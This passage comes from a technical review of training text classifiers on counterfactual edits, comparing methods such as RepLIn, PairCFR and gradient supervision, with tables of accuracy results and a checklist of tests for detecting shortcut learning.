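Here w is the strength of A's effect on B, a is the variance of A, b is the variance of B after the intervention, and u is the variance of the noise in X₁. This form assumes that X₁ is A plus noise. If all four equal 1, the condition requires a third of the data to be intervened on.

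The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In that same case, the crossed solution has a total training error of 2 − (1 − β)² and the correct one has an error of 1, so any amount of intervened data favours the correct solution. But with a 1% share of intervened data, the errors are 1.02 and 1, so training error barely distinguishes the two solutions.

#### Results on the windmill

The table gives accuracy in predicting A on intervened points, averaged over five runs. The total number of training points was always 40,000.

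| Intervened points | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | RepLIn with equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60.2% | 70.2% | 78.4% |
| 2,000 | 59.5% | 71.0% | 86.4% |
| 4,000 | 62.8% | 73.6% | 87.9% |
| 12,000 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| 20,000 | 76.9% | 73.7% | 88.5% |

With equal sampling, accuracy was nearly the same with 400 intervened points as with 20,000, so memorising a small sample was not the main problem. The main problem may have been that the shortcut still gave the right answer for 75% of the mixture. RepLIn did much better at every sample size, and its accuracy on ordinary points stayed near 96%.

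Part of the gain may come from a difference in the networks. According to the paper's appendix, the ordinary networks had to compress each point into a single number before predicting A, while RepLIn's could use two. The researchers allowed two because they found independence hard to enforce with one. Comparing networks with representations of the same size would separate the effect of the extra number from that of RepLIn's training method.

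The penalty also needs more interventional data when the graph is larger. In an experiment with five properties, the researchers intervened on one property and predicted another. RepLIn raised accuracy from 79.7% to 95.4% when half the data came from interventions, but by less than three percentage points when the share was 30%. At 10%, RepLIn did slightly worse than equal sampling.

#### Results on faces and comments

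The gains nearly disappear on real images and text. The researchers chose face photographs so that smiling and gender were related in the ordinary data and independent in the intervened data. In the ordinary online comments, they made toxicity match whether a comment mentioned women, and they removed that link in the intervened comments. The table compares RepLIn with equal sampling at the smallest and largest shares of intervened data.

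| Task | Intervened share | Ordinary accuracy: equal sampling | Ordinary accuracy: RepLIn | Intervened accuracy: equal sampling | Intervened accuracy: RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| Faces | 50% | 91.4% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| Comments | 1% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Comments | 50% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 74.5% | 75.3% |

Sreekumar and Boddeti emphasise the relative drop, the gap between ordinary and intervened accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. On faces with a 50% share, RepLIn reduced the relative drop from 11.3% to 4.7%. Most of that reduction came from lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. If RepLIn had kept the 91.4% ordinary accuracy of equal sampling, its relative drop would have been 10.3%.

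RepLIn also requires the developer to know which examples were intervened on, which property the intervention changed, and what normally causes that property. A developer who made the counterfactual inputs will know the first two but may have to guess the third.

### Training on inputs with most words removed

An auditor who masks words needs the classifier to behave sensibly on the masked inputs, so Hase and colleagues train on such inputs. For every text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This doubles the batch and keeps the ratio of original to masked texts at one to one.

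Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on a task about medical evidence, and accuracy did not drop on a fact-checking task. These figures compare one network per method on each dataset, and most of the individual differences are smaller than the margin of error.

To measure the benefit, Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from inference examples. Accuracy on these inputs was up to 22.9 points higher after the new training. The method of removal, such as deleting words or replacing them with a placeholder, also mattered much less. The test inputs came from the same kind of random masking as the training copies, so the gain applies to that one intervention.

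One common way to audit a classifier is to find the words whose removal most reduces its confidence in its answer. On yes/no questions about a passage, removing the words found by a random search lowered confidence by 56 points after ordinary training but only 32 points after training with masked copies. Much of the 56-point drop may therefore have been a reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

#### Whether the label should stay the same

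If a mask hides "great" in "The film was great", the remaining words no longer show that the review is positive. Hase and colleagues keep the label anyway and argue that the classifier should learn to give suitable probabilities. Suppose 60% of the reviews that reduce to "The film was" are positive. Across many such reviews, the usual loss is smallest when the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 60%, a reasonable answer when the evidence is missing.

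The argument assumes that the remaining words are fair evidence. In SNLI, a masked copy that loses its premise but keeps the giveaway "nobody is" still carries the label "contradiction", so training on it rewards the classifier for using the shortcut. Hase and colleagues wanted more meaningful audits and did not test whether the method increases reliance on shortcuts. A developer who wants to reduce that reliance should measure it before and after adding masked copies. Another option is a "cannot tell" label, but the classifier would then need a rule for how many missing words justify it.

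Random masks are also only a substitute for the masks an audit would use. Finding those masks during training could multiply the computation by up to 1,000. When the researchers made limited use of them, some of the resulting classifiers seemed no more robust to masking than ordinary ones.

### Losses that use the pairing

Ordinary training shuffles originals and edits together and discards the information about which edit came from which original. Several methods keep this information but use it in opposing ways. Some direct the classifier towards whatever changed between an original and its edit, while others try to preserve what the classifier learns from the unchanged context.

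#### Directing the classifier to the difference

Gradient supervision, which Teney and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the direction from an original x to its edit x*. The gradient g of the classifier's output for the new label shows which small change to x would raise that output fastest. The method adds a loss that is small when g points from x towards x*. Alignment of this kind can be written as

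L_grad = 1 − (g · (x* − x)) / (‖g‖ ‖x* − x‖)

Suppose an edit changes only the first of two features. A linear classifier that gives both features equal weight has a gradient at 45 degrees to the edit, so the loss is 1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a loss of 0.

The training step in CounterAL, the method that selects texts with fluctuating predictions, hides the unchanged features altogether. Deng and colleagues compare the numbers that represent the original and the edit, and set a mask for each feature i:

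mᵢ = 1 if |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| > t, and mᵢ = 0 otherwise

Training then minimises ℓ(m⊙x, y) + ℓ(m⊙x*, y*), where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature and y and y* are the labels of the original x and the edit x*. For an original (1.3, 0.8) and an edit (−0.7, 0.8), the second feature is the same in both, so m sets it to 0 and the classifier trains on (1.3, 0) and (−0.7, 0). The threshold t was 0.1 for reviews and inference and 0.03 for adversarial inference.

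This masking is the special training that added one to three points of out-of-domain accuracy in the earlier comparison of CounterAL's versions. It changed ordinary accuracy by about half a point, up in one case and down in the other. The masking helped even though new inputs are unmasked, because they have no partner.

Gradient supervision and masking can both worsen the harm from narrow edits, because they treat any robust feature the edit didn't change as spurious.

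#### Keeping the context

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, try to prevent this with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. For a text x, the loss is

L_con = −average over p of log[ e^(s(x,p)/τ) / ( e^(s(x,p)/τ) + Σₙ e^(s(x,n)/τ) ) ]

where p runs over texts in the batch with the same label, n runs over texts with a different label, s is the cosine similarity of two representations, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. The total loss is λ · L_con + (1 − λ) · L_pred. The batch always includes the edit of x among the texts with a different label.

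An edit is usually very similar to its original, so it has a strong effect in a small batch. Suppose τ is 0.5, one text with the same label has a similarity of 0.8 to x, the edit has 0.9 and one unrelated text with a different label has 0.1. The edit then supplies 49% of the sum in the denominator. With 30 unrelated texts, the edit supplies 13% and the unrelated texts supply 77%. The classifier needs more than the edited words to separate x from unrelated texts, so the loss encourages it to use the context. Qiu and colleagues found that larger batches improved accuracy at first, but then it levelled off or fell slightly.

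Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, add two penalties for the same purpose:

L = L_pred + α₁ · L_inv + α₂ · L_pair

L_inv treats the originals and the edits as two separate environments. It is the sum, over both, of the square of how quickly the error changes as all the classifier's outputs are scaled up or down, so it is zero when the same scale suits both. L_pair is the squared distance between the parts of an original's and its edit's representations that do not affect the prediction. Those parts should match, because the edit was supposed to leave everything irrelevant unchanged.

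Fan and colleagues use a calculation to justify training on both environments. A classifier trained on originals uses edited, unedited and spurious features, while one trained with edits uses only the edited features. If the three groups are equally strong, the first classifier has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the ideal classifier and the second has 0.71. Averaging the two classifiers raises the similarity to 0.87. In their experiments, removing the penalties usually lowered accuracy on outside reviews.

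#### How the losses compare

Qiu and colleagues ran most of these methods on Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews and inference pairs. The table gives average accuracy on four outside review collections and five outside inference tests. The first row gives results for training on the same number of unedited examples.

| Training method | Reviews: BERT | Reviews: RoBERTa | Inference: BERT | Inference: RoBERTa |
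|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 85.4% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 64.7% |
| Shuffled edits, usual loss | 86.3% | 87.6% | 52.7% | 63.8% |
| Paired edits, usual loss | 86.6% | 87.8% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Paired edits, gradient supervision | 86.6% | 88.1% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| Paired edits, Fan and colleagues' penalties | 86.3% | 89.0% | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Shuffled edits, contrastive loss | 87.2% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 65.3% |
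| Paired edits, contrastive loss (PairCFR) | 87.7% | 89.9% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

For RoBERTa on inference, training on shuffled edits with the usual loss worked slightly worse than training without edits. Putting each original in the same batch as its edits reversed this without a new loss. But with a third network, T5, pairing alone lowered accuracy on inference from 63.7% to 63.2%.

Gradient supervision had no consistent advantage over pairing alone, and with T5 on reviews it was 2.5 points worse. The contrastive loss improved on the usual loss in nearly every comparison, and combining it with pairing gave the best results throughout. PairCFR still reduced ordinary accuracy on inference, where RoBERTa scored 82.1%, compared with 85.2% without edits.

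The contrastive loss can also group texts that have little in common, such as the neutral examples in natural language inference. Leaving the neutral examples out of the loss raised BERT's accuracy on outside data from 53.9% to 55.6%.

### Choosing the mixture, weights and pairing

The mixing ratio should depend on how the edits affect the label. If they reverse it, versions of each original should appear equally often with every label. If a feature is redrawn without changing the label, a sensible starting point is to sample original and counterfactual inputs equally. The developer can raise the counterfactual share if the feature still has too much influence, but raising it lowers accuracy wherever the old correlation still holds.

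More edits per original can help if they change different things. Qiu and colleagues trained T5 on natural language inference with one to four edits per original. Going from one edit to four increased the training set from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, and average accuracy on five outside tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. Training on 20,000 originals without edits gave 61.2%. Most of the lead over this larger dataset came from one test, which adds misleading word overlap. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of varied edits from the benefit of more data.

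Each added loss needs a weight. Fan and colleagues recommend weights that bring the losses to a similar size, and found that the exact values mattered little. RepLIn was more sensitive to its weights. In a linear test with almost 28,000 random settings, raising the weight on dependence from 0.001 to 1 while leaving the other weight at 0.001 reduced the error on intervened data only from 1.89 to 1.76. The best combination reached 0.4, and a perfectly robust classifier would have scored 0.25. Developers should choose weights using held-out data that includes both ordinary and intervened inputs, because ordinary data alone will usually favour the weakest penalty.

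Pairing originals with their edits within batches takes little work, so it is reasonable to try first. The developer should also keep each original and its edits together when splitting the data into training and held-out sets. Otherwise the classifier may do well on a held-out edit partly because it has memorised the original.

The most useful figures during training are ordinary accuracy, counterfactual accuracy and the influence of the suspect feature, each reported separately. The relative drop in accuracy from ordinary to intervened points can be misleading on its own. On the windmill dataset with equal amounts of each kind of data, GroupDRO, which focuses on the group with the largest error, had a relative drop of only 2%, compared with 7% for RepLIn. But RepLIn was more accurate on both ordinary and intervened points, with 88.5% on intervened points against GroupDRO's 80.1%.

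With separate figures, a developer can also calculate when a gain on one kind of input is worth a loss on the other. On faces with a 5% share of intervened data, RepLIn gained 2.4 points on intervened photographs and lost 2.0 on ordinary ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if at least 46% of the photographs in use resembled the intervened ones. With a 50% share, it gained 0.9 points and lost 5.4, which raises that threshold to 86%. A lender who expects few young high earners but would lose a lot of money by misjudging them should weight the two kinds of error by cost as well as frequency.

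## Testing on the trained change, on other changes and on new data

A classifier trained on counterfactual inputs will usually do better on held-out inputs of the same kind. That alone doesn't show that it is more reliable, because it may handle other edits worse than before or do no better on natural text from a new source. A developer can distinguish these outcomes with four separate tests, provided they compare the classifier with one trained on a fair amount of ordinary data.

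### Four tests and two comparisons

| Test | Inputs | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Held-out originals | Applicants like those on file |
| Trained change | Held-out originals, edited in the same way as the training data | Applicants with a redrawn age |
| Other changes | Edits of a type that the training data lacked | Applicants with a redrawn postcode |
| New data | Natural inputs from another source | Applicants at a new branch |

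The four scores can move in different directions, so a developer should report them separately and not as one average.

Adding 1,700 edits to 1,700 originals doubles the training data, and more data of almost any kind tends to help. A fair baseline therefore trains on 3,400 originals, but many experiments don't include one. *iFlip*, for example, compares training on originals alone with training on the same originals plus their edits, which can show only that the edits are better than no extra data.

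Comparing training sets of equal size shows whether adding an edit improves the classifier more than adding an ordinary example. A developer with a budget also needs to compare sets of equal cost. By the earlier estimate, an edit costs as much as 2.4 ordinary labels, so the money spent on 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits would buy about 5,800 ordinary labels.

A small difference in accuracy between two classifiers can be due to chance. If both are tested on the same n inputs, and one is right and the other wrong on a share d of them, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of at most √(d/n). With d = 10% and n = 488, this upper bound is 1.4 percentage points. Lowering it to one point at the same d would require 1,000 test inputs.

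### The trained change

Kaushik and colleagues trained five types of classifier on film reviews and tested them on 488 original reviews and their revised versions. The table gives accuracy for three types: a linear classifier that weighs word counts, a Bi-LSTM (a small network that processes the words in order) and BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: revised | Bi-LSTM: original | Bi-LSTM: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
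|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8% | 76.2% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

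With 3,400 reviews, mixed training raised the linear classifier's accuracy on revised reviews from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 87.3%, and BERT's from 86.1% to 95.1%. Training BERT on 19,000 originals, over three times as many as the cost of the mixed set would buy, gave only 88.3% on revised reviews. But it gave 93.2% on original reviews, compared with 88.5% after mixed training, so the better purchase depends on which inputs the developer expects.

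Any loss of accuracy on original reviews was small. When revisions replaced some of the originals and the training set stayed the same size, the linear classifier lost 1.4 points and BERT lost 1.7, while the Bi-LSTM and the two classifier types not shown in the table gained between 1 and 4. BERT's loss amounts to eight of the 488 reviews, which could be chance. When the revisions were added to 19,000 originals instead, BERT lost no accuracy on original reviews. The linear classifier then reached only 76.2% on revised reviews, probably because revisions made up just 8% of its training data.

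The linear classifier trained only on revised reviews did well on revisions and poorly on originals, so revisions are not simply harder than originals. The difference arises because the old shortcuts point to the opposite label in revisions. A hostile review of a horror film still contains the word "horror" after an editor has made it favourable, so a classifier trained only on revisions could learn to associate the word with praise.

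Edited text can also be distinguished from original text. BERT learned to do this with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier could therefore learn to treat edited text differently, and held-out edits by the same workers would not reveal this. Edits by other people are a better test. Khashabi and colleagues tested on 339 yes/no questions that experts had edited for an earlier project. When an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question, training on crowd workers' edits gave a 9% advantage on the experts' edits at equal spending.

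#### Inference pairs

For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues collected four edits to each original pair, two to the premise and two to the hypothesis. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,670 originals and their edits (8,300 in all) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
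| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same number of training pairs, mixed training gained 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 on revised hypotheses. Editing the premise leaves the hypothesis unchanged, including any wording that used to give away the label, so a classifier that relies on such wording fails. Even training on 500,000 ordinary pairs did not prevent this, although on revised hypotheses it worked better than training on the edits. The loss on original pairs was 4.3 points, larger than for reviews.

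Kaushik and colleagues also trained a Bi-LSTM on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy on original pairs was 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary hypotheses and 44.0% after training on the mixed ones. Always guessing the most common label gives 34.7%, so the mixed data still contained some giveaway wording, but much less than the ordinary data.

#### Scoring both members of a pair

Accuracy on individual inputs can hide reliance on a shortcut. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a network given only the hypothesis classified 49.3% of individual test examples correctly, but never got both an original and its edit right. The network given both the premise and the hypothesis classified 81.6% of individual examples correctly, but got both the original and its edit right in only 63.5% of pairs.

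Further training on only the originals and their edits raised the pair score to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary data fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. This drop grew as the number of these training examples increased. When each round of training also included an equal number of freshly drawn ordinary examples, ordinary accuracy was 88.4% and the pair score was still 81.0%. The experiment has no baseline with extra ordinary data, but this matters less than usual because the network had already trained on all of SNLI, about 550,000 ordinary examples.

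### Other changes

Joshi and He tested whether training on one type of edit improves accuracy on others. For each of three types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 inference pairs from SNLI and 700 edits of that type made to those pairs. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each test set contained original pairs and edits of a single type. The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs.

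| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Replaced phrases | Quantities | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

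A classifier trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 67.8% on replaced words, where one trained on ordinary data scored 75.2%. Training on replaced words led to worse results than training on ordinary data for all five other types of change. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, perhaps because replacing a phrase often means replacing a word too. The results fit the linear model in which a classifier trained on incomplete edits ignores whatever the editors didn't change.

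However, the baseline in this table used a single sample of ordinary pairs, which happened to score high. Joshi and He's appendix repeats the experiment with five samples, and the baseline's average falls to 71.4% on insertions and 69.1% on quantities. Training on replaced words or replaced phrases beat the baseline's average on all six test sets. Only training on insertions did worse than the baseline, on four of the six, with the largest loss (9 points) on negations. The negation test set has just 80 examples, so even that loss is uncertain.

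The harm also depends on how much of the training data the edits make up. When edits of one type made up 10% of 7,000 inference pairs, the largest loss on any test set was 1.5 points. Accuracy on all types together rose from 71.4% to about 73%, whichever type the edits came from. The classifier still learned from the other 90% of the data to use the features that the edits had not changed.

Joshi and He ran a similar test on yes/no questions about a passage, with 683 edits among 9,427 training questions. Training on the edits raised accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons on edit types absent from training. For example, training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. In the other two, training on negations lowered accuracy on replaced words and on replaced phrases by two to three points. Together, the experiments suggest that narrow edits are risky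 mainly when they form half of a small training set.

#### New shortcuts from old habits

Editors can strengthen a shortcut they were supposed to break. Joshi and He found that Kaushik and colleagues' edits strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction in SNLI.

Two tests measured the effect. The first adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training with edits. The second uses real MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. On these pairs, training with edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

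The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and the label "follows from the premise". On HANS, a test collection built so that this link doesn't hold, both classifiers got under 10% of the difficult cases right.

### New data

Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review classifiers on three outside collections. They had trained one version of each classifier on 3,400 original reviews and another on the same number of reviews, half originals and half revisions.

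| Test collection | Linear: originals | Linear: mixed | Bi-LSTM: originals | Bi-LSTM: mixed | BERT: originals | BERT: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7% | 77.1% | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 61.2% | 66.5% | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp | 81.8% | 87.6% | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Mixed training was better in 14 of the 15 comparisons across all five types of classifier. The exception was the ELMo network, which scored 0.7 points lower on Amazon reviews. The test texts are natural and about other subjects, so the gains can't come from recognising the editors' habits.

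Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the corresponding test for inference. They trained RoBERTa on the 1,700 original pairs, on the 8,300 originals and edits together, and on five samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs each. They made 20 training runs in each round, varying the random seed and other settings, and tested on about 20,000 MNLI pairs.

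Training on the 1,700 originals plus 6,600 edits gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Results on most of the specially built test sets followed the same pattern. The exception was the "and false is not true" test, where adding the edits made the classifier do worse than training on the originals alone.

Joshi and He found a larger deficit on MNLI, where RoBERTa scored 70.0% after training with Kaushik and colleagues' edits and 73.8% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The deficit would be even larger at equal spending, because edits at 2.4 times the price of labels would make the mixed dataset cost as much as about 17,600 ordinary pairs.

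Khashabi and colleagues report a 4.5% gain on yes/no questions from another dataset, at equal spending and a price ratio of 0.6. The gain is weak evidence because the test had only 260 questions, which gives a single accuracy near 70% a standard error of almost three points.

### Why the reviews and the inference pairs disagree

Kaushik and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both compared training sets of equal size on new data, so the baseline does not explain their disagreement. A weaker baseline can easily mislead, though. Huang and colleagues would have reported a success if they had compared the mixed data only with the 1,700 originals.

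One likely reason is that the edits displaced so much ordinary data. The mixed reviews contained half as many originals as the baseline, and the mixed inference data only a fifth as many, since each original came with four edits. Huang and colleagues counted about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the mixed inference data and 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs, so the classifier trained on the mixed data saw less varied language.

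The new datasets may also have differed in which shortcuts they shared with the training data. Words like "horror" help to predict opinions of films but help little with clothes or restaurants, so a classifier that ignores them should do better on Amazon and Yelp. MNLI's hypotheses were collected in much the same way as SNLI's, and negation words predict contradiction in both, so a classifier that relies on those words loses little by moving from SNLI to MNLI. Neither study tests this explanation, but it would account for the lack of any gain on MNLI despite large gains on revised premises.

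Stronger networks gained less from the edits. Averaged over the three outside review collections, the edits raised the Bi-LSTM's score by 12.8 points and BERT's by 4.3. For inference, Joshi and He found that BERT gained half a point and RoBERTa, which had learned from more text beforehand, lost 3.8. They suggest that such a network can already learn from the few ordinary examples that break a shortcut. But in Qiu and colleagues' later comparison, BERT gained less than a point on outside reviews from shuffled edits, so its larger gain in the original study may be partly due to the details of training.

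The variety of the edits also matters. Joshi and He started with insertions only and added one edit type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. But collecting more edits did not keep adding variety. Training on edits gave higher MNLI accuracy than training on ordinary pairs with fewer than about 2,000 examples, but lower accuracy with more. For the yes/no questions, performance on outside data fell as the number of edits grew. A developer who sees a gain in a small pilot should therefore repeat the comparison at the final dataset's planned size.

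### Tests on recent language models

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. Developers now often build classifiers from much larger language models to judge answers, filter harmful requests or score text for use in training. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that these classifiers still learn shortcuts, but few of the experiments compare edited examples with an equal number of ordinary ones.

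#### Larger models still follow shortcuts

Matton and colleagues trained six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a deliberate shortcut. The shortcut was either the writer's stated opinion of a maths solution or the gender of the attorney or paralegal in a biography. One value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the training examples with one label and 5% of those with the other, and the researchers reversed this link in the test data.

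AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.06 on maths and 0.27 on occupations. Training on balanced data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, gave 0.69 and 0.94. The untrained models also did badly on the maths task, with an AUROC of 0.11, because they tended to agree with the stated opinion.

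These figures cover only the trained change, but the study adds a useful comparison. Instead of changing the training data, a developer can edit each new input to show every value of the shortcut and average the classifier's predictions. Under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, the shortcut value s shifts the log-odds of the prediction by

λ(s) = log( P(s | positive) / P(s | negative) )

With two values and a 95% link, the shift is log 19 ≈ 2.9 up or down. If a biography's job details alone imply a 70% chance that the person is an attorney, the classifier will give 98% for one gender and 11% for the other, which average to 54%. The average is too close to 50%, but it keeps the biographies in order because it rises with the strength of the evidence in the job details.

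Equal averaging gave AUROCs of 0.70 on maths and 0.91 on occupations, close to the results of training on balanced data. It requires no training, but the developer must know the shortcut, and each prediction requires several edits and runs of the model. If averaging works as well as training on the edits, the developer can choose whichever needs fewer resources.

#### Ordinary accuracy can rise

Several recent experiments report gains on ordinary data. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. One language model rewrote each response so that the verdict should flip, and another checked the rewrite. The judge was then trained both to assess single responses and to pick which of the two versions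 meets the criterion.

Macro F1 on ordinary test data, averaged over six criteria, was 90.4 when the pairs were added to the ordinary training examples and 87.9 without them. The gain ranged from 1 point on unsafe content to 4.7 points on invented facts. Part of it may come from the additional training that the extra examples provided. The reported variation comes from running the same trained judges ten times, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change with retraining.

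How the developer uses the pairs also matters. Zangooei and colleagues trained one model on the ordinary task and another on the pairs, then averaged their weights. The best averages scored 86.6, below ordinary training alone. According to their analysis, averaging moves every part of the model towards the one trained on pairs, including parts for which the pairs carry no information. Joint training can leave those parts alone.

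The quality of the edits also affects ordinary accuracy. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, adding validated edits raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%, a much smaller gain than on counterfactual pairs. *Macro* (2026) compares several generators on two multilingual topic-classification datasets. Edits from its own generator improved accuracy on both, while edits from a simpler prompting method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

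Inference examples remain harder to edit than topic examples. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models write edits meant to change a BERT classifier's prediction. In English, 87% to 92% of the topic edits succeeded, but only 43% to 51% of the inference edits did. An edit can fail because it was poor or because the classifier missed a real change. Wang and colleagues conclude that imperfect edits limit the gains from training on them.

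#### Filters and reward models

A safety filter that improves on one new collection may not improve on another. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) trained a filter on 100,000 additional examples, generated with instructions such as to use synonyms or change the tense. With these examples, the filter's F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.59 on the ToxicChat collection but fell from 0.83 to 0.78 on WildGuard, and it changed little on two other collections.

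*SafetyPairs* (2025) comes closest to a comparison with ordinary examples. It turns unsafe images into very similar safe ones and adds them to small training sets for simple classifiers. These classifiers did better on held-out natural images than classifiers trained on conventional, unpaired examples. The result matches Joshi and He's finding that edits help most when data are scarce, but it does not show what happens with larger datasets.

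Stronger pretraining does not remove every shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary training, about 22 points more than BERT. On toxic comments, however, RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst group was 55.7%, below BERT's 59.0%. Neither model was trained on edits, so the comparison shows only that the need for correction varies with the task.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, have similar problems with features such as length and formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) responds to Joshi and He's warning about narrow edits by aiming each edit at a specific known bias. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses edits that change more than intended. For example, an edit that improves an answer may also add bullet points, and the reward model may learn to score bullet points higher. The method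 therefore adds pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so that the model learns not to reward formatting when the content is irrelevant.

The recent work suggests that counterfactual training can help more than just weak, outdated networks. It does not overturn Huang and colleagues' result, because that would require comparing a modern classifier trained on edited examples with one trained on as many ordinary examples, and testing both on natural data from a different source.

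### Signs of failure

Some failures show up only in tests designed to find them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety filter whose training data label every prompt containing a term such as "malware" as unsafe. The filter catches most harmful requests but also refuses students, journalists and people seeking help. XSTest exposes this problem with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to avoid "bombing" a test at school. A filter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts.

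A classifier that wrongly flags fewer harmless comments can also miss more toxic ones. When Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's patterns with one correction method, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight demographic groups than one corrected with single words, but less accurate on toxic comments about each group. Overall accuracy would not show this tradeoff.

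| Sign of failure | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The classifier gets worse at its normal work | Held-out ordinary data, with a baseline trained on as many ordinary examples |
| It gets an original right and the edit wrong, or the reverse | The share of pairs in which both answers are right |
| It has learned the editors' habits | Edits of the same type by different people or a different model |
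| It handles the trained edit type but neglects other features | A separate test set for each edit type, including types left out of training |
| The edits have created or strengthened a keyword shortcut | Examples in which the keyword appears with the opposite label, or a harmless phrase that adds the keyword |
| It avoids false alarms by missing real cases | Both error rates, reported separately for each group |
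| The gain comes only from having more data | A baseline with as many ordinary examples, tested on new data |
| The gain would cost less to get another way | A baseline with as many ordinary examples as the same money would buy |
| The gain holds for one new source only | Natural data from several sources, reported separately |
| The gain disappears as the dataset grows | The same comparison at several training sizes |
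| The result depends on a lucky sample | Repeated training with different random seeds and different samples of ordinary data |
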